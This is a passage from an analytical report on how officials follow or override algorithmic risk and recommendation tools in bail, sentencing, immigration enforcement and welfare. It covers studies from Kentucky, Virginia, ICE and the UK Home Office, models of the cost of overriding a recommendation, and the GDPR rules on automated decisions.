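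This range shows how much the answer depends on earlier use of the labels. It is not a confidence interval. Albright calculated it from central estimates, and those for the period before the law rest on less than three months of data, so the true uncertainty is wider. The 50% and the 30–40% also describe different people, since the 50% covers all low- and moderate-risk defendants. (McKay's article attaches the 50% to defendants just below the cut-off.)

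Defendants on either side of the line between 5 and 6 had almost the same score and, after the law, the same recommendation, but those labelled "low" avoided money bail about 10 percentage points more often. Judges treated scores from 6 to 13 much alike. An agency that removes recommendations but keeps labels or coloured bands may therefore still steer decisions at the cutoffs.

### New information or less blame

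One of two theories Albright compares is that a recommendation might change a decision by giving judges information about the defendant's risk. If that were all it did, Kentucky's recommendations should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level, because that level automatically determined the recommendation.

Alternatively, the recommendation could reduce the blame a judge expects if the decision goes wrong. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. When a judge sets bail that keeps someone in jail who would have caused no trouble, nobody finds out. In Albright's model, the judge compares two expected costs:

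cost of money bail = chance that it leads to detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone

cost of release without it = chance of a missed hearing or new arrest × blame for the mistake

Suppose money bail has a 40% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 1, and release has a 15% chance of going wrong, which brings blame that the judge counts as a loss of 4. The expected loss is 0.4 for money bail and 0.6 for release, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, its expected loss falls to 0.3 and the judge chooses release, even though the judge still believes that the risk is 15%.

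The increase in lenient decisions fits the theory that recommendations reduce blame, not the theory that they only convey the risk level. The clearest case is defendants charged with misdemeanours who scored zero. Judges could see without a label that these defendants were low risk, since they had no criminal history and a minor charge, but the share who avoided money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

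However, judges may instead have followed the recommendation because they felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was easier than giving even a short reason for disagreeing. The recommendation may also have changed how they interpreted the risk label. A label such as "moderate" ranks a defendant against others but does not show how often such people miss court, so a judge who learns that the legislature wants them released may conclude that moderate risk is lower than it sounds. Albright's data cannot distinguish these explanations from reduced blame, and Albright claims only that the results are consistent with reduced liability.

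Some anecdotal evidence directly supports blame as the mechanism. Albright cites New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later killed people, partly because the bail did not match his risk assessment. Leniency can therefore be more dangerous for an official when the recommendation is harsh, just as it is safer when the recommendation is lenient.

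*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a more general theory in which a recommendation changes what decision-makers want as well as what they believe. The model predicts that people with less experience, or less information about a case, will depend on recommendations more. In a welfare office, recommendations would then have more influence on new caseworkers and in cases with little information on file.

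### A large effect that freed few people

An earlier analysis of the same reform, Stevenson and Doleac (2018), found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by only 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

The two results are compatible partly because they use different comparisons. Out of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants, about 31 avoided money bail before the law and about 47 did afterwards. Full compliance would have meant all 100. The 16 extra defendants are an increase of about half over the original 31, but less than a quarter of the 69 who could have benefited. The median judge still set money bail for nearly two-thirds of the people whom the law recommended releasing without it. The law had a large influence even though judges often overrode its recommendation,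 because their earlier decisions were so far from what the legislature wanted.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Albright counts decisions not to set money bail, whereas Stevenson and Doleac count people who leave jail. Many defendants with money bail pay it and are released. If someone hasn't paid within 24 hours, a pretrial officer tells the court, and the judge can change the terms. Before the law, 63 of the 100 defendants left jail although only 31 had avoided money bail, so roughly 32 of the other 69 must have been released in one of these ways.

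If the 16 extra defendants had been typical of those 69, about 9 of them would otherwise have stayed in jail, but releases rose by only 4. Judges may have dropped money bail mainly for people who could have paid it, or demanded more from the rest. This illustrates how a recommendation can change far more decisions than outcomes, though the comparison is rough because the two studies cover different periods and samples.

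The gain also did not last, and within a couple of years the release rate was below its level before the reform. Judges may have stopped responding to the recommendations, or they may have kept responding but become stricter with everyone. Comparing defendants with and without a recommendation would remove a trend shared by both groups, but Albright's data end in June 2013, shortly before Kentucky switched to a different tool.

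Stevenson and Doleac emphasise the judges' incentives. Kentucky's judges have to win elections, and they believe voters punish them for releasing someone who reoffends but not for jailing someone harmless. In New Jersey, where governors who supported bail reform appointed the judges, jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included risk assessment. New Jersey changed much else at the same time, so the contrast only suggests that judges' incentives matter.

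### Virginia's judges and the young

Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines statewide in 2002. For people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences whom the guidelines would send to prison or jail, a low score produced a recommendation of *diversion*. Diversion means probation, another community sanction or a shorter term in jail instead of prison. The legislature wanted to divert the 25% of these offenders who posed the least risk.

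The recommendation had some influence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders whose scores fell just either side of the cut-off for recommending diversion from prison or jail. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of all the people who qualified, and the overall incarceration rate did not fall. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high ones.

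Compliance varied greatly between judges. The strictest diverted around 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%, according to the 2018 analysis, and the spread was similar in Kentucky. A lenient judge would have diverted many of these people without a recommendation, so some of the spread is unrelated to the tool. But the spread shows that the recommendation had not made sentences uniform, which is one of the usual reasons for introducing such a tool.

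Judges also tended to disagree with the recommendations about young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so under the score, youth was a reason for a harsher sentence. Courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for a milder one, because they consider young people less to blame for their actions. Full compliance with the recommendations would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 points relative to older defendants, but the increase was 4 points with judges deciding.

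These judges may have fully agreed that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend, but they did not accept that this prediction called for a prison sentence. Treating every such override as a mistake assumes that the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent future crime. The later version of the study, which Stevenson and Doleac (2024) published under the same title, found no detectable gain in public safety from the tool. Its simulations suggest that strictly following the tool's recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

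Judges were more likely to use their discretion to be lenient with white defendants who had high scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no statewide increase in racial disparities, but disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the tool.

Virginia also built a score for sex offenders into its guidelines. A higher risk category raised the minimum recommended sentence for sexual assault, but only the upper limit for rape. Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report that sentences became longer for sexual assault, as intended, but shorter for rape. Raising the upper limit only allows a judge to be harsher, but when the minimum rises, a judge who keeps to the old sentence departs from the recommendation.

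That explains why the rape rule might do little, but not why sentences fell. In the 2019 paper, Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than holding someone who would not have reoffended. With a low-risk rating on file, a judge might feel safer passing a shorter sentence. If so, the blame mechanism worked against the designers' aim here. This hypothesis is based on a fairly small number of cases, and nobody has tested it directly in Virginia.

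### A tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software since 2012 to help officers decide whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. The software could originally recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release.

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions shortly before and after that date. The share of people ICE released, with or without a bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now recommended detention in more than 90% of cases. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the tool's recommendation.

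Before the change, ICE officers rejected recommendations to release well over half the time but almost never rejected recommendations to detain. This imbalance was the main reason the change was so effective, because the new software recommended detention for many more people. An overall override rate would have hidden the imbalance. For comparison, Hausman cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that Virginia judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it.

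Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence explains the pattern. A judge can depart from a risk score without anyone's approval, whereas an ICE officer's supervisor can reverse the officer's decision. Fear of blame could have the same effect, since an officer could easily be blamed if someone released against the tool's advice committed a crime. The data are consistent with both explanations, and both probably matter.

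Unlike Kentucky's reform, ICE's software update does not isolate the effect of a recommendation. When ICE removed the release option, it also changed how the tool scored flight risk and made it refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. Hausman says the data cannot show how much of the fall came from the new scores and how much from the new recommendations. The records contain no demographic information, so Hausman could not tell whether the update affected some nationalities more than others.

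The officers' own attitudes were also changing. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020), a working paper based on ICE records from 2013 to 2019, found that officers began departing from the tool's advice in February 2017, soon after President Trump took office and four months before the update. A gradual shift that began in February would not by itself produce a sudden drop in June. But it means the update reached officers who had already begun to detain more people, and who might have resisted a change in the opposite direction.

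Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* reports that an ICE spokesperson confirmed the release option had been removed from the software and said officers still made the final custody decisions. Officers had the same authority to release people in July as in May, but they released about half as many.

### Whether overrides make decisions more accurate

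An official who overrides a recommendation may disagree with the prediction or with the cut-off used to turn it into a recommendation. For example, a judge may predict that a defendant is more dangerous than the score indicates, and later events can prove that prediction wrong. Or the judge may accept the score but apply a different policy because they want to release fewer people.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests judges' predictions separately from their strictness. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The paper compares the results with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80 with the lowest scores. If 15 of the judge's 80 miss court or face a new arrest, and only 13 of the algorithm's 80 would have, the judge's overrides have made the decisions less accurate. A stricter judge who releases 60 is compared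 with the algorithm's lowest-scoring 60, so strictness alone does not count as a mistake.

Some defendants whom the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have engaged in misconduct such as missing court. Defendants reached judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people, but some judges released nearly everyone with a given range of scores while others released far fewer. Angelova and colleagues tracked how misconduct changed from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate what it would have been if a judge had released everyone in that range.

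In the large mid-Atlantic city the researchers studied, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by choosing their overrides at random. Overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The results were similar when the researchers used other estimation methods or counted only violent crimes.

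The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also relied too much on details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

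Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the study included 62 judges, so the successful tenth was about six people. Six is enough to show that some judges can probably improve on the algorithm, but too few to say with confidence what sort of judge does so.

A court would also have difficulty identifying these judges. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, so the court could not pick them out by their override rates, and the defendants involved looked similar on paper. They had similar years of experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. A court that discouraged overrides to improve accuracy would therefore restrain its best judges along with the rest.

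The 2.4-point difference is between judges who have the algorithm and an algorithm deciding alone. It does not show that the tool made judges worse, because judges without it might have made even more mistakes. The test also works only if everyone agrees on the goal. Under bail law in that city, judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases a risky teenager out of sympathy has made an error by that standard. The same decision by a Virginia judge at sentencing might be legitimate.

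Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that, in a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, recommendations of alternative punishment made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge followed such a recommendation, compared with 25.71% when the judge imposed incarceration instead. This simpler comparison of outcomes can easily mislead, though Tulane presents it as a sign that following the advice reduces reoffending.

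But judges chose whom to incarcerate. If they chose people who seemed dangerous for reasons the score missed, those people would have reoffended more often whatever their sentence, and the gap would be evidence that judges overrode the score in the right cases. Stevenson and Doleac avoided this problem by comparing people just above and just below the cut-off, and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

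### Changing policy through a cut-off

A small change to a cut-off can have large effects even if officials often disagree with the tool. Suppose a benefits office lowers the score at which its software recommends refusal from 80% to 60%, so that 600 more claims a year carry that recommendation. Caseworkers refused 40% of these claims without the recommendation. If they refuse 60% with it, the office turns down 120 more claimants a year, even though the eligibility rules have not changed and caseworkers still make every decision.

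Kentucky's legislature made its choice in a public law, so voters could see the recommendation and argue about it, while ICE made its choice through a software update. Hausman argues that officials should make changes of this kind as openly as they make other policy. Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained and published the ICE tool's rules, and conclude in *Manipulating Risk* that its recommendations followed enforcement policy more than evidence of risk. Before the rules were published, an outsider could have known that the risk assessment existed without knowing what result it was built to produce.

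Publishing the cut-off is not enough, because changing how the score is calculated can have the same effect as moving the cut-off. On 18 March 2011, the first day of Albright's study period, Kentucky revised its checklist, raising the points for a pending case from 5 to 7. A defendant with a pending case and no other risk factor therefore moved from low to moderate risk without having done anything new. Kentucky had good statistical reasons to update its weights from time to time, but the judge, who was consulted by phone, heard only the risk label.

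An agency can check for such shifts before it installs an update by running the old and new versions on the same few thousand past cases. If the new version recommends refusal or detention for many more of them, someone with authority over the policy can decide whether the agency wants that. The test takes little time because the software can process old files without involving officials.

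## What officials must do to disagree

An official who disagrees with a recommendation usually has to do something extra before the system will record a different decision. Suppose the software recommends refusing a tenant's housing benefit claim, but the caseworker thinks the income figure on the claim is right. One click on "accept" may send the refusal letter. To pay the claim, the caseworker may have to write a reason, get a supervisor's approval, or both.

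The office can also limit how long the caseworker has to change an answer, and keep a permanent record of who departed from the recommendation. Designers can learn from written reasons where the tool goes wrong, and a supervisor can catch a careless override. But if the office applies these steps only to disagreement, it makes disagreeing harder than agreeing.

### The price of an override

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, gives an idea of how much such a cost might matter. Say that correcting a wrong recommendation is worth 1 to the official, and that replacing a right one with a wrong decision loses 1. Overriding also costs c, which covers the time, the effort and any worry about having to defend the decision later. If the official thinks the chance that the tool is wrong is p, then:

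expected gain from overriding = p − (1 − p) − c

The official gains from overriding only when p, the probability that the tool is wrong, is greater than (1 + c)/2, where c is the burden of overriding. If there is no burden, the official overrides whenever the tool is more likely to be wrong than right. At c = 0.4 the threshold rises from 50% to 70%, and at c = 1 the official never overrides.

Now suppose the software recommends 100 refusals, and the caseworker judges the chance of a mistake in each file accurately:

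| Files | Chance that the recommendation is wrong | Caseworker overrides at c = 0 | Caseworker overrides at c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10% | No | No |
| 20 | 40% | No | No |
| 15 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 5 | 90% | Yes | Yes |

The tool alone would be right in 72.5 cases on average. Without the new form, the caseworker's 20 overrides correct 13.5 mistakes and cause 6.5, for 79.5 right decisions. With the form, 5 overrides correct 4.5 mistakes and cause 0.5, for 76.5 right decisions. The form has made decisions worse, but a manager who audited only the overrides would conclude that it was working well, because the share of overrides that are right has risen from about 68% to 90%.

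Making overrides harder can also improve decisions. Suppose a caseworker thinks the recommendation is wrong in 60% of 15 files, but it is wrong in only 40%. Overriding all 15 would correct 6 mistakes and cause 9, so discouraging those overrides would leave 3 more decisions right. Most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues reduced accuracy when they overrode the algorithm, so making overrides somewhat harder might have improved their average results.

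Mistakes are rarely equally bad, though. If wrongly detaining someone is three times as bad as wrongly leaving them free, an official who faces no burden for disagreeing should override a recommendation to detain once the chance that it is mistaken passes 25%. If the burden is 0.4 times as bad as wrongly leaving someone free, that threshold rises to 35%.

### How staff accept and reject IPIC's recommendations

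The UK Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to select people for immigration enforcement action. IPIC applies fixed rules and does not learn from data. Much of what the public knows about it comes from redacted training guides that the Home Office released after freedom of information requests. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, describes these guides in detail in *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025), its complaint to the UK's data protection regulator.

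The Home Office first piloted IPIC in 2016 and has since added rules for several kinds of action. Some rules help staff trace people who have lost contact or prepare to remove people from the country. Others identify people who could report online, or who could be detained when they report in person. Another set recommends passing a person's details to other parts of government, which might then stop their benefits or charge them for medical treatment.

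A manager chooses the type of action and assigns the recommendations to a group of caseworkers. For each person, the screen has tabs for matters such as documents, barriers to removal, family and vulnerability. Some of the guides also tell caseworkers to check the Home Office's main case databases. The caseworker then has up to three options:

| Response | Explanation required | Time to change it |
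|---|---|---|
| Accept | None | 5 days |
| Reject | A reason from a menu | 20 days |
| Put on hold | A reason from a menu | Stays open until accepted or rejected |

The menu of reasons for rejecting a recommendation includes "reason not listed", with an optional box for details. For removals, the caseworker must also update other databases after a rejection so that IPIC doesn't recommend the same person again. A hold is supposed to be brief, for example while the caseworker asks a manager for advice. The rules for sharing details with other departments don't allow holds.

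The 5-day and 20-day limits apply to most but not all of the rules. For people refused under the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives EU citizens the right to stay after Brexit, acceptances and rejections both take effect when the next weekly batch arrives. Under the guide on online reporting, staff should change an acceptance only if they made a mistake. The guide doesn't cover when to reverse a rejection.

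The Home Office keeps each recommendation for at least five years. Staff can search for a person and see what IPIC recommended, whether a caseworker accepted it and when, so the caseworker's decision stays visible long after the period for changing it ends.

### Do these steps push staff towards accepting?

Privacy International calls the differences between accepting and rejecting a recommendation "design nudges". It argues that accepting usually harms the person and so should receive closer scrutiny, yet only rejecting requires an explanation. In an earlier article, *Automating the hostile environment*, the group asks what would stop officials with targets and backlogs from rubber-stamping recommendations when that is so much less work. It also objects that the guides tell staff to accept only appropriate recommendations without explaining how to weigh, for example, a person's vulnerability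 against the risk they pose to the public.

In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, decided a dispute over releasing the documents. According to its *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that a member of staff considers every recommendation and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. The Home Office also said that it had no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, and that accepting one has no effect until staff enter the action in the main casework system.

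That last point could weaken Privacy International's argument. A caseworker who accepts a recommendation for online reporting must then set the person up on it, which could easily take longer than rejecting the recommendation by choosing a reason from a menu. Staff with a backlog would then have an incentive to reject. If a colleague carries out the action instead, accepting is quicker for the caseworker, and the colleague may treat the matter as settled. The published material doesn't include timings for either response.

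The absence of targets is weaker evidence than it may seem, because staff can feel pressure without them. One guide tells managers to alert the team that maintains the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". This is a reasonable way to find a faulty rule, but Privacy International's account of the guide mentions no similar instruction for too many acceptances.

The same imbalance limits what the Home Office can learn from the reasons. The guides say that reasons for rejecting recommendations help to identify problems in the rules and the data. This works only for mistakes that caseworkers notice. When a caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation, nobody records why, so the designers have no explanation to learn from.

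The effect of the time limits is harder to interpret. Caseworkers can undo a rejection for 20 days, so they may see it as a safer first choice than an acceptance, which would encourage rejections. But a caseworker who reconsiders on day 10 can still change a rejection into enforcement action, and can no longer withdraw an acceptance in IPIC. The limits therefore disadvantage the migrant when a caseworker reconsiders, even if they don't affect the first decision.

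An extract from the Home Office's evaluation of IPIC reports an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous process. Privacy International treats this as a sign that the department knew of the risk of rubber-stamping. The increase could equally mean that the new rules picked more suitable cases, as the Home Office intended. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison with caseworkers who can't see IPIC's recommendations.

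The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often when rejecting, and recommended changing the menu. If the options don't match staff's reasons, they spend time on the menu and designers learn very little from their answers.

### The complaint to the regulator

Privacy International's complaint, filed on 18 August 2025, asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using IPIC, or at least to bring it into line with data protection law. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the ICO was looking into the claims. The ICO appears to have announced no decision by early December 2026, and Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, gives no outcome.

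The delay may have little to do with the merits. Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026) reports that the ICO says it lacks the resources to deal with unprecedented demand. Meanwhile, Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026), a report for Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC among the tools the Home Office is testing or using.

The 2024 notice does not settle the complaint either, because it is only a decision that the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret. The ICO accepted the department's description of human review, which the user guides supported, but the guides describe what staff should do and are not evidence of how carefully they do it. Whether such a review counts as a human decision is a separate legal question.

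### When there is no way to record a disagreement

In November 2026, the ICO reprimanded the Home Office over a different system, Helios, which replaced an older system for border checks on 2 October 2024 (ICO, *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, 2026). Wrong information in such a system can lead officers to hold a traveller for extra checks.

Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. Helios users had to report a mistake to whoever owned the original data, but the Home Office had not set up a dedicated way to do this. It also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting.

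Between 2 and 11 October 2024, staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the relevant records. Border officers got a temporary reporting system more than a year later. The Home Office acknowledged that some staff may not have reported mistakes because they didn't know how. An office that counted only successful corrections would have found very few and might have concluded that the data were accurate.

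A form can also leave out the answer an official wants to give. Privacy International's complaint covers a second Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the department says it stopped using in August 2023. Caseworkers used it in three-monthly reviews of people on immigration bail who had to wear GPS ankle tags. It could recommend keeping the tag or switching to a handheld tracking device, but could not recommend ending the tracking. No version of the standard review form covered that outcome either.

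Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when the Home Office says it used the tool in all cases, officials carried out 1,768 reviews. They kept 1,542 people on ankle tags, moved 210 to handheld devices and ended tracking for 16, or 0.9%. Those 16 decisions must have differed from whatever the tool recommended. The full override rate is unknown, because officials may also have rejected recommendations to keep or change the device. The figures also don't show how many of the other 1,752 people should not have been tracked.

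The tool's training materials suggest that a supervisor's approval was needed for only one of the two recommended outcomes. An authorising officer had to approve a move to a handheld device, while a caseworker who kept someone on an ankle tag received only feedback. A caseworker could therefore need approval to follow a lenient recommendation and none to reject it. Approval also worked against the lenient outcome in US immigration detention, where supervisors sometimes overruled officers who wanted to release people. An office that wants to know which outcome its procedures favour has to look at the steps required for each outcome as well as those required to disagree with the tool.

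### A tool that judges ignored

Judges in Pennsylvania could freely disregard a risk assessment tool's recommendation, but following it took effort. The state's criminal courts began using the tool, the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, in 2020. It uses factors such as age and previous convictions to estimate whether a person will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. Its designers hoped it would help judges find people suitable for alternatives to prison.

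For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials across Pennsylvania and found that judges routinely ignored the state's sentencing risk assessment tool. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Some didn't know their courts were supposed to be using it, and one had wondered whether its recommendations would come by email.

After years of opposition from activists, lawyers and academics, the state's sentencing commission had removed risk scores and detailed risk figures from what the tool showed judges. The tool now only advised judges to order "additional information" about defendants at low or high risk, usually a report from a probation officer, which can take 60 days. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

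The model above can include this if accepting a recommendation costs a:

threshold for overriding = (1 + c − a)/2

If following the advice carries a burden of 0.4 and ignoring it carries none, a judge ignores it whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 30%. A judge who thought the report useless would probably ignore it even without the extra burden. In many counties the reports contained little that judges could not learn by talking to the defendant, and in others the reports already included a different risk assessment.

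Judges in Kentucky and Virginia could also depart from recommendations, yet the recommendations still changed some decisions, so Pruss's interviews don't show that judges will ignore any tool they are free to ignore. Most of the Pennsylvania judges wanted more data, and over half would have liked better information, such as which programmes work best for people whose crimes involve drugs. Distrust was a secondary reason for ignoring the tool, though many judges worried about racial bias and about losing sight of the individual defendant. Requiring judges to complete a form before ignoring the tool might have increased the number of reports without making them more useful, and might have kept some low-risk defendants in jail longer.

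### What a very low override rate can mean

Spanish police use VioGén to assess the danger that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. It is often cited as a system that officials hardly ever disagree with. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the system assigns a risk level, which they can raise. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's level in about 95% of cases. Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025.

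From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what kinds of help they could receive. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal objected that a ministerial regulation, not an act of parliament, governed the data that job centres collected for profiling. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

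The override rate limits how many mistakes officials can correct. If 10% of profiles are wrong and clerks change 1%, at least 9% of people still have the wrong profile. If only 1% are wrong, the same override rate could mean that clerks caught every mistake. Judging whether officials correct enough mistakes therefore also requires an independent estimate of how often the tool is wrong. This would have been difficult to get for the Polish profiles because nobody could directly observe which kind of help a person should have received.

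Officials can also disagree without leaving an override in the log. Police officers and job centre clerks entered the answers the systems used. An officer who thought a woman was in danger could choose more serious answers where the facts were unclear, and the system would then assign the higher risk level the officer wanted. The log would show that the officer agreed with the system, although the officer's judgement had determined the result.

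An office can test for rubber-stamping more directly by adding some recommendations that it knows to be wrong to the ordinary queue, with someone ready to stop any that an official accepts. If officials override only 1% of all recommendations but catch 90% of the planted mistakes, they are reading the files. If they catch 5%, the low override rate is a serious problem. The planted mistakes would have to be as subtle as the tool's real ones, or the test would flatter the staff. (The software fault in Allegheny County amounted to an accidental version of this test.)

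### Making officials answer for their decisions

Officials may check recommendations more carefully if they expect to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a flight simulator in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who did not. This accountability applied whether or not students followed the aid, unlike a form that officials fill in only when they disagree.

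In a newer experiment, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu tested statements about who is responsible. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the system asked whether the physician wanted to revise.

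Liu and Wu compared four groups. One read that physicians bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another read that physicians shared it equally with the AI's developers. In the third, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", the system raised the question of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The fourth, a control group, had no responsibility rule.

| Group | Final diagnoses that were correct | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
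|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.4 points (−8.9 to 9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to 0.7) |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 12.5 points (4.3 to 20.7) |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible had no detectable effect, yet many offices rely on a policy stating that the official remains responsible for the decision.

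The dynamic group agreed with the AI and revised its diagnoses more often than the control group did, so its better results did not come from resisting the AI. The group with equal responsibility also did both more often than the control group, at a rate not significantly different from the dynamic group's, but its final accuracy was far lower. The groups had started with similar accuracy, so the dynamic group was probably better at choosing when to revise. Its members' confidence also matched their accuracy most closely.

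The result is promising but needs repeating. Each group had only 24 physicians, and none of them faced a patient, a manager or a lawsuit. Liu and Wu attribute the result to when the cue appeared. However, they also describe showing each group its own prompts during the cases, so the wording may have mattered as much as the timing. They did not measure whether physicians felt more or less responsible.

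A permanent record can have different effects depending on what it contains. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (2023), Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read chest X-rays with AI results that were sometimes wrong. Wrong results led the radiologists to make mistakes, but fewer when they believed the hospital would delete the AI's result than when they believed it would stay in the patient's file. If the result stays on file, the radiologist can be blamed for contradicting it. This was a small pilot study, and it tested a record of the AI's output, not of the radiologist's own reasoning.

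### Reasons for accepting, and review by sample

An office that wants reasons without discouraging disagreement could ask for them with every decision. In the model, agreeing and disagreeing then take the same extra effort, so the threshold returns to 50%. But this takes more time. If giving a reason takes two minutes and caseworkers override 10 of every 100 recommendations, asking for reasons only when they override takes 20 minutes per 100 cases, and asking every time takes 200.

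Another possibility is to ask officials for a reason only when they accept the tool's output. If the effort of giving a reason is weighted at 0.4, an official would override whenever the chance of a mistake exceeded 30%. This rule would suit decisions such as detention, where wrongly accepting is much worse than wrongly rejecting, but would be a poor choice if the tool is usually right and officials tend to be overconfident.

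Reasons for accepting a recommendation are also easy to write without thinking. The Home Office's tool for reviewing ankle tags supplied caseworkers with standard text, including the words "I have decided it is proportionate". An auditor reading that later could not tell whether the caseworker had considered the case. A form could instead ask for a fact from the file that the recommendation doesn't mention, so that the caseworker would at least have to open it.

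Managers could instead review a random sample of decisions, as the Home Office does for the IPIC rules on sharing people's details with other departments. Its managers check some accepted and rejected cases and can reverse either. A 2021 inspection report, which Privacy International quotes, describes staff checking 100 cases a month. Privacy International objects that this leaves most decisions unreviewed. It also found no evidence that the reviewers have more training or information than the caseworkers.

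The first objection is right about individual mistakes. If caseworkers accept 1,000 recommendations a month and 50 of those acceptances are wrong, a random sample of 100 will include about 5 of the mistakes and miss the other 45. Sampling is more useful for estimating how common mistakes are, but 100 cases is a small sample even for that. If 1% of acceptances were wrong, the sample would contain no mistakes 37% of the time. Reviewers should also judge the file before seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's answer.

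Sampling might also make caseworkers more careful, since they could have to explain any acceptance. The flight-simulator experiment makes this plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it on officials, and none compared reasons for accepting with reasons for overriding, menus with free text, or different time limits for changing an answer. The 2005 review by Kawamoto and colleagues found that asking clinicians to record why they had not followed advice improved practice. That supports making overrides take more effort when the advice is good, but an immigration or benefits office can't assume that it is.

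An office could make the missing comparison by randomly assigning caseworkers to four groups, which would have to give reasons only when they override the algorithm's output, only when they accept it, in every case, or never. The office would then have to fully review a random sample of cases from each group, because override rates alone would not show which group made better decisions.

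## Legal tests for whether a human really decided

An office that lets staff accept a recommendation with one click can still report that a person made every decision. Whether that is legally true matters to the people affected, because European and British rules on automated decisions apply only where no person really decided. A court applying these rules has to identify the point in the workflow where the decision was made. In the tenant's housing benefit claim, that could be when the caseworker signed the refusal, or weeks earlier, when a score sent the claim to a fraud investigator.

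### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted this right as a ban in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. The ban applies even if nobody complains.

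Despite the ban, an organisation may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that EU or national law authorises. A benefits office would normally need such a law. The law must contain safeguards, which according to the court include at least the person's rights to have a human intervene, to express their view and to challenge the decision.

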